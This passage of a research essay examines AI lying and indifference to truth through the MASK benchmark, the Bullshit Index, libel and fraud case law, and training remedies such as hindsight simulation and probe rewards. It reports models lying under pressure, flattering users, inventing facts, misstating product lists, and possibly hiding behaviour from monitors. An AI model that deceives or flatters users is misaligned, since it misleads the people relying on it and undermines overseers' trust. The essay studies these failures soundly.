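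The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where the false answer would be useful, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal. In some examples, the model privately receives facts that its instructions encourage it to misreport, like the shop assistant with its list.

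Ren and colleagues find out what a model believes by asking it about the proposition three times without any pressure. If the answers agree and the question is yes-or-no, they also ask two related questions to check for consistency. A model whose answers vary or conflict is classed as having "no belief". A second language model then works out which answer the first gave under pressure. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, one that matches it counts as honest, and a vague answer or refusal counts as evasive. On a sample of 150 examples, the automatic labels agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

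MASK and the Bullshit Index can give quite different results for the same speaker. The table applies both to the assistant with eight jackets. In the last row, he gives every jacket a 50% chance of being waterproof and has no consistent belief about any of them.

| How the assistant answers | Answers MASK would count as lies | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Says what he believes | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Always says the opposite | 8 of 8 | 0 |
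| Affirms all but one that he doubts | 3 of 8 | 0.62 |
| Affirms all eight | 4 of 8 | Undefined |
| Reverses his answers to half the customers | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| Affirms four at random, with no belief about any | 0 of 8 | Undefined |

MASK tests whether a statement contradicts the speaker's belief, and the index is meant to measure whether the belief affected the statement. MASK cannot distinguish Jerry, who would rather have had a true excuse, from Louise, who does not care. MASK is better at detecting lies, but neither method gives a bad score to the man who makes up all his answers.

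In one version of the first published results, which covers 32 models, xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the highest honesty rate, at 47.6%, and was evasive or had no belief in the remaining quarter of examples.

After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where that verdict was honest or lying. If it had been confessing only to please the questioner, it would also have claimed to have lied when its answers were honest. This is some evidence that the model kept its view of the facts under pressure but ignored or suppressed that view when answering.

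A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3's activations toward honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Steering could hardly have made the model report views it did not have.

It is less certain that MASK measures lying in the traditional sense, because a liar must intend the hearer to believe the lie. Ren and colleagues wrote this intention into the scenarios but did not check it separately. In some scenarios, the user asks for a false statement. Scale Labs, which ranks models on the benchmark, says that about half of the disinformation prompts do so directly. A model that writes a false press release on request is not deceiving the person who asked for it, although it may be helping that person deceive others.

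MASK also overlooks some deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes an answer about rodents at a church in which the model invented several details, including that the church was working with pest control. MASK did not count this as a lie because it checked only whether the model lied about the staff knowing of the rodents, and the model had not. MASK also does not count misleading omissions, so it misses paltering. These gaps matter more when judging a particular answer than when comparing models.

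### Larger models and honesty

Ren and colleagues compared 27 models by the amount of computing used to train them. Larger models were much more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.873 between computing and accuracy. But the correlation between computing and the honesty score was −0.599, which would mean that larger models tended to lie more.

Part of that result comes from the benchmark's scoring. The honesty score is 1 minus the proportion of lies, so evasion and lack of belief count the same as honest answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters lied in 13.1% of examples, was honest in 13.9%, and was evasive or had no belief in the other 73%. Its honesty score is 86.9%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark* at the forum LessWrong suggested leaving out the evasive and no-belief cases and scoring honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies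 combined. That gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 63% and the small Llama 51%.

Ren and colleagues anticipated the problem. When they excluded examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and training compute was still negative but weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run. In a footnote to their forum post, *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident only that models do not become more honest with scale, not that models become less honest. Their data support only the more modest conclusion. Larger models also gave consistent answers to the belief questions more often. A false statement that would have been a bluff from a small model may therefore be a lie from a large one that has a belief about the answer.

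Later results show that developers can improve the score. On Scale Labs' ranking, which uses the 500 private examples, scores ranged from about 42 to 96 in October 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 72, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 when it reasoned before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own figures, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most models were honest about 45% of the time on an adjusted measure, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 88.3%.

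Differences this large between models of the same period suggest that training matters more than size, as Ren and colleagues proposed. More reasoning does not reliably help either. On Scale Labs' ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher when it reasoned first, but o3-mini's score fell from 49.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.8 at its highest.

A model can score high on MASK and still evade often. Scale Labs notes that models are evasive or have no belief in about 25% to 35% of responses. A model can also be honest on MASK and deceptive elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players, and compared their success with their MASK scores. GPT-5 scored high on MASK and was about average as an impostor. With only 12 models, none of the statistical tests showed a reliable relation between the two. Deceiving players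 who have agreed to the game may not be dishonest, but the result illustrates a limit of MASK, which tests single answers to single prompts.

### Looking for bluffs

MASK already collects much of the data needed to measure absent belief. If a model with no consistent belief makes a definite claim under pressure, the claim is a bluff, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Ren and colleagues grouped such cases with refusals because they were looking for lies. A study of indifference could count them separately and compare them with cases in which the model admitted that it did not know. The comparison would need care, because a model may give varying answers to a badly worded question even if it could answer a clearer version.

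A second approach uses the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of effort. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the psychological theory that lying takes mental work, because a liar has to represent the truth and suppress it. A bullshitter does not need to represent the truth. The study has models play truth-tellers, liars and bullshitters and compares how much text they generate while reasoning. Its hypotheses are that liars will generate the most and bullshitters the least.

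The prediction fits the visitor who invents directions better than it fits Louise, who knows what the weather in Chicago is like and ignores it. It also concerns models told to play a bullshitter. Their reasoning may be short because the instruction to disregard the truth makes the task easy. Whether an ordinary chatbot reasons as briefly when it bluffs to a customer would need a separate test, with no instruction to bluff and a question that researchers have already established has no answer.

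## How the law treats careless statements

Judges had to decide how to treat statements made without concern for their truth long before chatbots existed, usually with less evidence about the speaker than a researcher can get from a model. They have generally treated such statements like lies, but the leading cases define the careless speaker more narrowly than Frankfurt does, and some excuse a speaker who never wondered whether he was right.

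### The right to use steam

In 1883, the directors of a Plymouth tramway company told investors in a prospectus that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power instead of horses. The Act allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The Board refused consent except on certain stretches, and the company failed. A shareholder, Sir Henry Peek, sued the directors for deceit. The Court of Appeal ruled for Peek because the directors had no reasonable grounds for their statement. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed the decision because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote.

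Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He treated recklessness as a form of speaking without belief, since someone who does not care whether a statement is true "can have no real belief" in it. The test is therefore whether the speaker honestly believed what he said, regardless of his motive.

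Fraud in this sense is wider than lying on the traditional definition, because the speaker need not think that his statement is false. It is also narrower than indifference to truth. The patriotic orator who happens to believe the cherry-tree story would tell it even if she didn't, but her belief is honest, so she does not commit fraud under Herschell's test. Contrary to his reasoning, a person can be careless about whether a statement is true and still believe it.

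Herschell also required the speaker to be aware of his own ignorance. An earlier judge, Lord Cairns, had said that people who assert something without knowing whether it is true are as responsible as if they knew it was false. Herschell took this to mean people who were conscious of not knowing, because otherwise it would cover everyone who innocently says something untrue. The visitor who points the way to the station is conscious of guessing. Herschell did not discuss a speaker who has no belief and has not noticed this. Such a speaker would fail the test of honest belief but would not meet the requirement of awareness. This is rare in people, who usually either believe what they assert or know that they are guessing, but it may be common in chatbots.

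Herschell said that a speaker who "had shut his eyes to the facts", or had purposely not inquired into them, was as fraudulent as a liar. He also treated a lack of reasonable grounds for a statement as evidence that the speaker did not believe it.

English libel law has a similar rule. Alexi's *What is the test for recklessness with the truth?*, a legal research page, quotes Lord Diplock's statement in *Horrocks v Lowe* that the law treats someone who publishes a falsehood "without considering or caring whether it be true or not" as if he knew it was false. Diplock did not count it as reckless to reach a positive belief carelessly, impulsively or irrationally. His phrase "without considering" could cover a speaker who never thought about whether the statement was true.

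### Serious doubts

American libel law uses similar words for a rule that is easier on the speaker. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official suing over a false statement about his official conduct must prove "actual malice". Despite the name, this means that the speaker knew the statement was false or made it "with reckless disregard" of whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. The case concerned an advertisement in the *New York Times* that contained errors about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Alabama. Some of the newspaper's earlier stories contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that having them in its files did not prove that the *Times* knew of the errors, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the required state of mind themselves.

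In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court gave "reckless disregard" a different meaning from Frankfurt's indifference to truth, although the two sound alike. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's false claim that money had passed between a union leader and a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson. St. Amant had no personal knowledge of the matter, had not checked it with people in the union office, and gave no thought to whether the statement was defamatory. The Louisiana Supreme Court considered this reckless, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. Thompson had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the claim, and had not done so.

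Justice White, writing for the majority, acknowledged the objection that this rule "puts a premium on ignorance" because a publisher who does not investigate will have fewer doubts. He accepted this drawback because he thought a stricter rule would deter people from criticising officials. Justice Fortas, the only dissenter, thought St. Amant had a duty to check such a serious accusation, and called his use of it "casual, careless, callous".

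White limited the defence of good faith. A defendant is unlikely to persuade a jury that he believed a story if he made it up or based it wholly on an anonymous phone call that he never checked.

The English test in *Derry v Peek* depends on whether the speaker believed what he said, while the American test in *St. Amant* depends on whether he doubted it. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same state of mind.

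| What the speaker of a falsehood thinks | Fraud in *Derry v Peek* | Actual malice in *St. Amant* |
|---|---|---|
| He knows it is false | Yes | Yes |
| He seriously doubts it | Yes, unless he still honestly believes it | Yes |
| He knows that he has no idea | Yes | Yes, if he therefore seriously doubts it |
| He has never wondered | Unclear, since he has no belief but is not conscious of his ignorance | No |
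| He believes it for bad reasons | No | No |

Edwina, in the fourth row, made the weight-loss pill commercial without wondering whether the pill worked. Frankfurt would consider the commercial a clear case of bullshit.

### Four levels of fault

Criminal law has a more systematic ranking. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the *Model Penal Code* (1962) as a template for state criminal laws. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault. For the results of what someone does, they are:

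- He acts purposely if causing the result is his conscious object.
- He acts knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- He acts negligently if he should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the conduct one could expect of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation.

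Suppose a car dealer tells a customer that the brakes are sound, and the customer dies when they fail. The dealer was reckless if he had heard the brakes grinding and chose not to mention it. If it never occurred to him to test them, he was at most negligent. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is normally manslaughter, a lesser crime than a knowing killing, but it is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The code treats someone as knowing a fact if he is aware that it is highly probable, unless he actually believes otherwise. Where a law does not say what level of fault a crime requires, recklessness is enough.

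The code therefore often treats recklessness much like knowledge, but only if the person noticed the risk. A speaker with no doubts and no view would normally be at most negligent. Perjury is an exception because the code defines it to include a material false statement under oath that the witness "does not believe to be true". A witness who invents a date commits perjury even if he has no opinion on whether it is right, and the definition does not expressly require him to be aware of a risk.

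### What could count as awareness in a model

A chatbot's low confidence in its answer could be a counterpart to serious doubts. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could often estimate whether their own answers were right. If a model gave "3 July" as Kalai's birthday while its internal estimate of being right was close to 1 in 365, it would have given an answer it rated as almost certainly false. DeVilling's imagined model, which is 70% sure of each trivia answer, is less clearly reckless, because each answer is probably true and *St. Amant* quotes an earlier ruling that required "awareness" of "probable falsity". Under the *Model Penal Code*, the verdict would also depend on the stakes, since a 30% chance of error would be a grave risk in a dose of medicine but hardly in a quiz.

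Finding low confidence with a probe might not be enough to show that a model was aware it could be wrong. Google DeepMind's wide sense of "know" covers any factor that a probe could find, but in *Sullivan* the Court did not accept that having the facts in the files amounted to knowledge. Researchers could get closer to showing awareness by testing whether the confidence estimate affects what the model does elsewhere, such as whether it declines its least certain questions once wrong answers lose points. If it does, its flat assertions when errors carry no penalty would look like a decision to ignore a risk, although a critic could still say that nothing in the model was conscious of that risk.

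A model's written reasoning may provide more direct evidence of doubt. If the model writes that it cannot find the date, that 3 July sounds plausible, and that the user wants a definite answer, the text is comparable to a publisher's internal memo. However, a model may leave out what influenced its answer, so it may have had doubts that its reasoning does not mention.

White's point about made-up stories is harder to apply to AI. He could assume that people who invent a story know they invented it. Hicks and colleagues maintain that ChatGPT produces true and false sentences by the same process. If so, the fact that a model made up a statement is not enough to show that it doubted the statement. A court would first need evidence that the model could tell recalling a fact from inventing one.

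### Whose state of mind the courts examined

American courts have so far rarely had to answer these questions, because the defendants are companies. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and asked for a summary. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT first replied that it could not access the internet or read documents there. It later told him that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit was against the attorney general of Washington state, and Walters was not a party to it. He sued OpenAI.

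ChatGPT's first reply makes the invented summary look worse than an ordinary error, because the reply contained the fact that should have stopped the model from inventing one. But the reply may have been a standard phrase that had no effect on what the model wrote next.

OpenAI argued that Walters had to identify particular people in the company who knew the statement was probably false, and that nobody there had seen it before he sued. It added in a footnote that a plaintiff was highly unlikely ever to prove actual malice when the statement was "a computer output". Walters replied in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that this would let companies release a machine that defames people and escape liability because no human was involved. He noted that *Sullivan* concerned a newspaper, where people handled everything before it went to print.

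OpenAI presented ChatGPT's warnings that it might be wrong as evidence of care. Walters thought they proved that OpenAI knew of the danger, and compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". But the gossip has doubts about a particular rumour, whereas OpenAI knew that some of ChatGPT's answers would be false without knowing that this one was.

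In May 2025, the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. As the law professor Eric Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the judge examined the company's conduct, not the model's inner workings. She found no actual malice because OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce errors and had warned users about them. She rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, since that would make developers liable for every error however much care they took. She also ruled against Walters because Riehl had not believed the accusation and Walters admitted that it had not harmed him.

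Walters offered no evidence to rebut OpenAI's expert, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a stronger case would fare. As evidence of care, the expert cited OpenAI's fine-tuning of its models with human feedback, among other things. Such preference training can reduce falsehoods, but *Machine Bullshit* found that one version of it made models bluff more. A better-prepared plaintiff might have asked what the raters rewarded. Goldman also points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard the judge used to assess its care.

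On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a libel case over chatbot statements. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbot Bard and other Google AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. He also says that Google deliberately biased its model against him, which he claims to have learned from the chatbot itself (Claims Journal, 2026). Judge Adams wrote that it was too early to "discount the possibility" that the AI could "review and understand its own programming". At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not find that the AI can do this.

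The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that a chatbot's statements about matters such as its maker's bias are neither admissions by the maker nor evidence of the facts. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear might well agree that its maker was biased against them. Volokh thought Starbuck had a better argument in claiming that Google kept publishing the accusations after its executives and lawyers knew about them. If Starbuck can prove this, the people responsible had the relevant knowledge, and he does not need to show what the model represented. Walters, by contrast, never asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

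Two other cases may involve standards that are easier for plaintiffs to meet. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google because an AI summary of search results said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, customers cancelled contracts and the company is seeking more than $100 million. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it would normally need to prove only negligence to recover for its losses.

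On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued an injunction forbidding Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies that had appeared in its AI summaries. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes it as the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for such summaries. German law does not generally require proof of fault for this kind of injunction, so the court could stop the statements without deciding what Google or its model knew. Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal.

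### Duties that do not depend on a state of mind

Lawmakers can also impose a duty of care without changing the definition of fraud. Herschell thought there was much to be said for making careless statements in a prospectus unlawful, but said that this was a matter for Parliament. LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* notes that Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act 1890 the following year, which required directors to have reasonable grounds for statements in a prospectus.

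*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar standard for AI systems, under which developers should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognise this. Like Cohen's test of the text alone, the standard does not require an evaluator to prove that a model intended to deceive anyone or had any doubts, but it does depend on what an AI system could reasonably be expected to recognise. DeepSeek-V3's birthdays would probably fail, since even earlier models could often estimate whether they would answer a question correctly. The paper also proposes institutions to test systems before and after release, with standards that rise as the technology improves.

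The main objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture the evaluators and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. A libel court has some of the same power, but it decides one disputed fact after hearing both sides, while an evaluator's errors could affect what every approved chatbot says on a subject. Limiting the standard to matters that are easy to verify, such as whether a court case exists, would reduce the danger but leave out many political and medical controversies. The standard would also miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because it applies only to false ones.

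Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are more concerned with falsehoods too minor for anyone to sue over. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible and confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. The harm accumulates, they argue, as such output degrades shared knowledge in science, education and public life. They find that European law imposes only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly in particular sectors, and they propose a general duty for language model providers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. One precedent they cite is a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it had been told about them.

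Cumulative harm is hard to turn into an enforceable duty. Claude's invented finding about poetry and memory is a good example of careless speech, but Illingworth recognised it at once and lost nothing, and no court could say how much it had damaged public knowledge. A regulator would have to judge a model's output as a whole, perhaps by setting a maximum rate at which its summaries may misstate their sources. That would be workable where the source is available for comparison. It would be much harder for contested historical or political questions, because a democratic process can decide which answer a provider must favour but not which is true.

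## What a separate category would change

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks by the remedies they share. It separates misuse from misalignment because stopping a malicious user takes different measures from stopping a misaligned system. By that standard, indifference to truth deserves its own category only if it needs remedies that lies and honest mistakes do not. The category a problem is placed in also affects how much attention it gets. The paper describes severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, and leaves mistakes out of the rest of its plan.

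### Why the usual remedies might fail

The researchers say mistakes happen because a system lacks abilities or information, so the main remedy is a more capable system. For misalignment, they want overseers to find out what the system knows. If an overseer asked about a plan's side effects, for example, the system would have to answer honestly or decide to hide them, and the researchers expect that decision to be visible in its internal workings.

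Neither remedy makes a system's statements depend on its beliefs. In the simulated shop, the assistant had a list of the products' features and made false claims anyway. *Machine Bullshit* measures the link between the list and the claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. Preference training reduced the value from 0.575 to 0.269. The researchers conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it. The MASK results also suggest that ability is not enough, since larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

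Looking for concealment fails when a chatbot praises an essay without assessing it, because the chatbot has no low opinion to hide. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which two AI systems answer the same question and a human evaluator tries to reward the better-informed one. Neither system has a preference for misleading her. All their strategic behaviour comes from the reward for being chosen, and the paper interprets this incentive as a form of sycophancy. If sycophancy arises this way, developers need to change how evaluators choose, because looking for deceitful intentions will not fix it. DeVilling similarly writes that preference training "codifies indifference as policy."

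### Remedies that developers already have

Besides making models more capable and searching for secrets, Google DeepMind's plan proposes amplified oversight for faults that a flawed reward has encouraged, such as sycophancy. Amplified oversight aims to give feedback as good as a human could give if she understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. One version trains two copies of a model to show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. This could expose a chatbot's unearned praise for an essay, whether or not the chatbot had an opinion of it.

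Researchers are also developing ways to find a system's reasons. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a test based on posts in which people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In one example, the poster had not tipped when collecting a takeaway meal. The user said he thought the poster was in the wrong, and the assistant agreed. The test then asks whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion if the user had not shared his opinion. The right answer is yes, because the model had sided with the poster in 14 of 15 neutral trials but against him in 4 of 5 trials that included the user's opinion.

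This is close to the counterfactual test for indifference, but it varies the user's opinion instead of the model's belief. The model's belief about tipping may have changed, though one stranger's opinion is a weak reason for that.

Remedies for mistakes can help with bluffs too. The researchers recommend shields, which check an AI's actions for safety before it carries them out. Similarly, a program that looks up every court case a chatbot cites would catch an invented case whether the chatbot was lying, guessing or sincerely mistaken. Where a harm has several causes, the researchers advise combining measures from each area.

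This reply refutes the claim that indifference needs new tools. Developers would still have to use the existing tools to measure whether a model's statements depend on what it represents as true. Accuracy scores do not measure this, and lie detectors measure it only when the model believes something contrary to what it says.

### Judging advice by its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a change to preference training. They suspected that raters reward misleading advice because they judge it before anyone has acted on it. Raters have to predict the outcome, and the advice influences their prediction.

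Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and an assistant makes her 90% sure that the cheapest one is 8K. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives the assistant a high rating. If the television is not 8K, the purchase is worth −1. The assistant can raise her expectation by talking without changing what the purchase is worth.

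Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model, uninfluenced by what the assistant said, then simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that her television is not 8K. The rater chooses between two assistants only after this simulation. In the main version, called partial hindsight, customers learn only whether the product they bought meets their needs.

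The researchers used the online shop and the small Llama models that later appeared in *Machine Bullshit*, and added two similar settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. A larger Llama model acted as the customer, the rater and the outcome simulator. Training used 10,000 comparisons per setting, and testing used 1,200 new scenarios. A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

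After training on immediate ratings, Llama 2 received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71, which was worse than buying nothing. After training with partial hindsight, its rating was 0.41 and the purchases scored 0.18. With a second training algorithm, purchases scored −0.51 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training with partial hindsight. The method still worked when Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, but the score was slightly lower, at 0.12.

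The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3. Participants asked about features and prices, received replies that the models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

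| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally right after the conversation. The difference appeared only once they knew what they had bought. The study covered just ten shopping scenarios, and participants did not spend their own money, but the gap in regret is large.

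Both versions of Llama 3 began as the same model and had the same product lists, and neither kind of training searched for hidden beliefs. Changing the feedback was enough to make the advice more truthful, which supports the view that information and lie detection are not sufficient. This result does not show that indifference needs its own category, because better feedback is also Google DeepMind's first line of defence against misalignment. It also does not separate indifference from lying. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions were 8K when its product list showed otherwise, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options was 8K.

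The new reward also depends on outcomes rather than truth. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which the assistant's list showed on a $950 model and a $770 model. Llama 2, trained with partial hindsight, told her that the $950 model was the only one with them. She bought it, and her purchase would have scored about 0.81. The researchers describe this as withholding information, but the claim that it was the only one was false, and the assistant's list contradicted it. She would have been content because she never learned about the cheaper model.

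An unchecked claim that turns out to be true earns the same reward as a checked one, but guessing earns less over many customers. For a customer who would otherwise buy nothing, an unchecked claim helps on average only if it is more likely to be true than false, as with guessing on an exam that takes off a point for a wrong answer. An assistant that uses its list will do better than one that always says yes, so rewarding good outcomes should usually make an assistant's statements depend more on its information, even though nobody rewards that directly.

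The effect outside shopping was smaller. On one set of hallucination tests, Llama 3's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A measure of how far its answers shifted with users' preferences fell from 0.685 to 0.667, which suggests that training it to be a truthful shop assistant hardly reduced its sycophancy.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in the findings of a computational linguistics conference. The main comparisons in *Machine Bullshit* are between models before and after training on immediate ratings, so they don't show whether hindsight training lowers the Bullshit Index.

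Hindsight also helps only when somebody can notice the consequence. A buyer can find out whether a television is 8K, but someone whose chatbot always takes his side in quarrels may never discover that the advice was bad. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users preferred the models that affected them this way and rated those models as more trustworthy. A rater who saw only the user's later satisfaction might reward the flattery again.

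The shop example probably overstates the harm that current chatbots do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people's decisions less polarised and, where there was a right answer, more accurate on average. A more sycophantic model reduced polarisation less, but at current levels sycophancy did not outweigh the useful information. The paper warns that the balance may differ where people's identity or self-esteem is involved.

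### Training on a model's internal signals

A more direct remedy would reward a model for acting on its own signs of doubt. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried this in *Features as Rewards*. Its researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, using factual claims that a stronger model with web search had labelled true or false. When a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma wrote a correction or retraction, and other probes scored that revision to set the reward.

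Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new prompts. Only about 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma writing fewer false claims. The rest depended on a system that kept checking Gemma's text and inserting corrections. These are the company's figures for its own method. The probes also learned from outside labels, so they may detect something Gemma does not treat as a sign of falsehood. If Gemma does represent its claims as doubtful, though, the method addresses ignored belief more directly than hindsight does.

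Google DeepMind warns in its plan that training on a monitor's signal could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Goodfire tried to avoid this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so that Gemma could not earn rewards by altering its own activations, and says the probes still worked afterwards. A separate category could affect how developers respond to the warning, since they might take it more seriously for a model that lies to protect a goal than for one that makes claims without regard to what it believes. But developers seldom know which kind of model they have, and training can weaken a detector whatever the model's motives.

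### Six cases

The table classifies six statements under three schemes. The two-way split uses Google DeepMind's short definitions, with "know" in its ordinary sense. The three-way split treats lies, honest mistakes and bullshit as mutually exclusive categories. The counterfactual test is whether the model would have said the same thing, for the same reasons, whatever it believed. Every statement except the true product claim causes some harm.

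| What the model does | Two-way split | Three-way split | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies a defect that it has on file | Misalignment | Lie | Indifferent if it would deny the defect for the same reasons with a clean file |
| Praises an essay it never assessed | Mistake | Bullshit | Indifferent if a low opinion of the essay would not have changed the praise |
| Invents an answer to an unanswerable question | Mistake | Bullshit | Unclear, because it has no belief to vary |
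| Repeats a joke as advice | Mistake, unless it recognised the joke | Honest mistake if it took the joke seriously, otherwise bullshit | Not indifferent if recognising the joke would have stopped it |
| Makes a true product claim that nobody checked | Neither, because there is no harm | Bullshit | Indifferent if it would say the same while believing the claim false |
| States a sincere false belief from bad training data | Mistake | Honest mistake | Not indifferent, because another belief would have changed the statement |

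Both the two-way and three-way schemes count a sincere false belief as honest error, but the two-way scheme also counts an invented answer as one. Correcting the training data would fix the false belief. No data can supply the answer to an unanswerable question, so the model has to learn to decline, and tests that reward guessing discourage declining.

Whether the unearned praise for the essay is misalignment or a mistake depends on the meaning of "know." In Google DeepMind's wide sense, it is misalignment, and the company's remedies for sycophancy apply without a new category. In the ordinary sense, it is a mistake, and a developer might respond by making the model a better judge of essays. That would help only if the model then based its feedback on its judgement.

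The three-way split and the counterfactual test disagree about the model's denial of the defect, which can be both a lie and indifferent to truth. Comparing the denial with the file would expose it either way, but what to do next depends on why the model made it. If the model denies defects because denials have pleased customers, a reward that accounts for the customer's later experience should help. If it is concealing this defect to protect a goal of its own, the same reward may only teach it to choose lies that customers will not discover.

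For the joke, as with the glue on pizza, the remedy depends on whether a reminder would change the advice. Better recognition of sarcasm would help only if a reminder would change it.

Sorting answers only into lies and honest errors would miss the true product claim, and a rater who knew the claim was true would reward it. A third category would flag the chatbot's habit of answering without regard for truth. As with the chatbot that approved the sound contract, the answer was harmless, but the same habit may harm the next customer. A developer could detect it in advance by removing the feature from the product list and asking again to see whether the chatbot still claims it.
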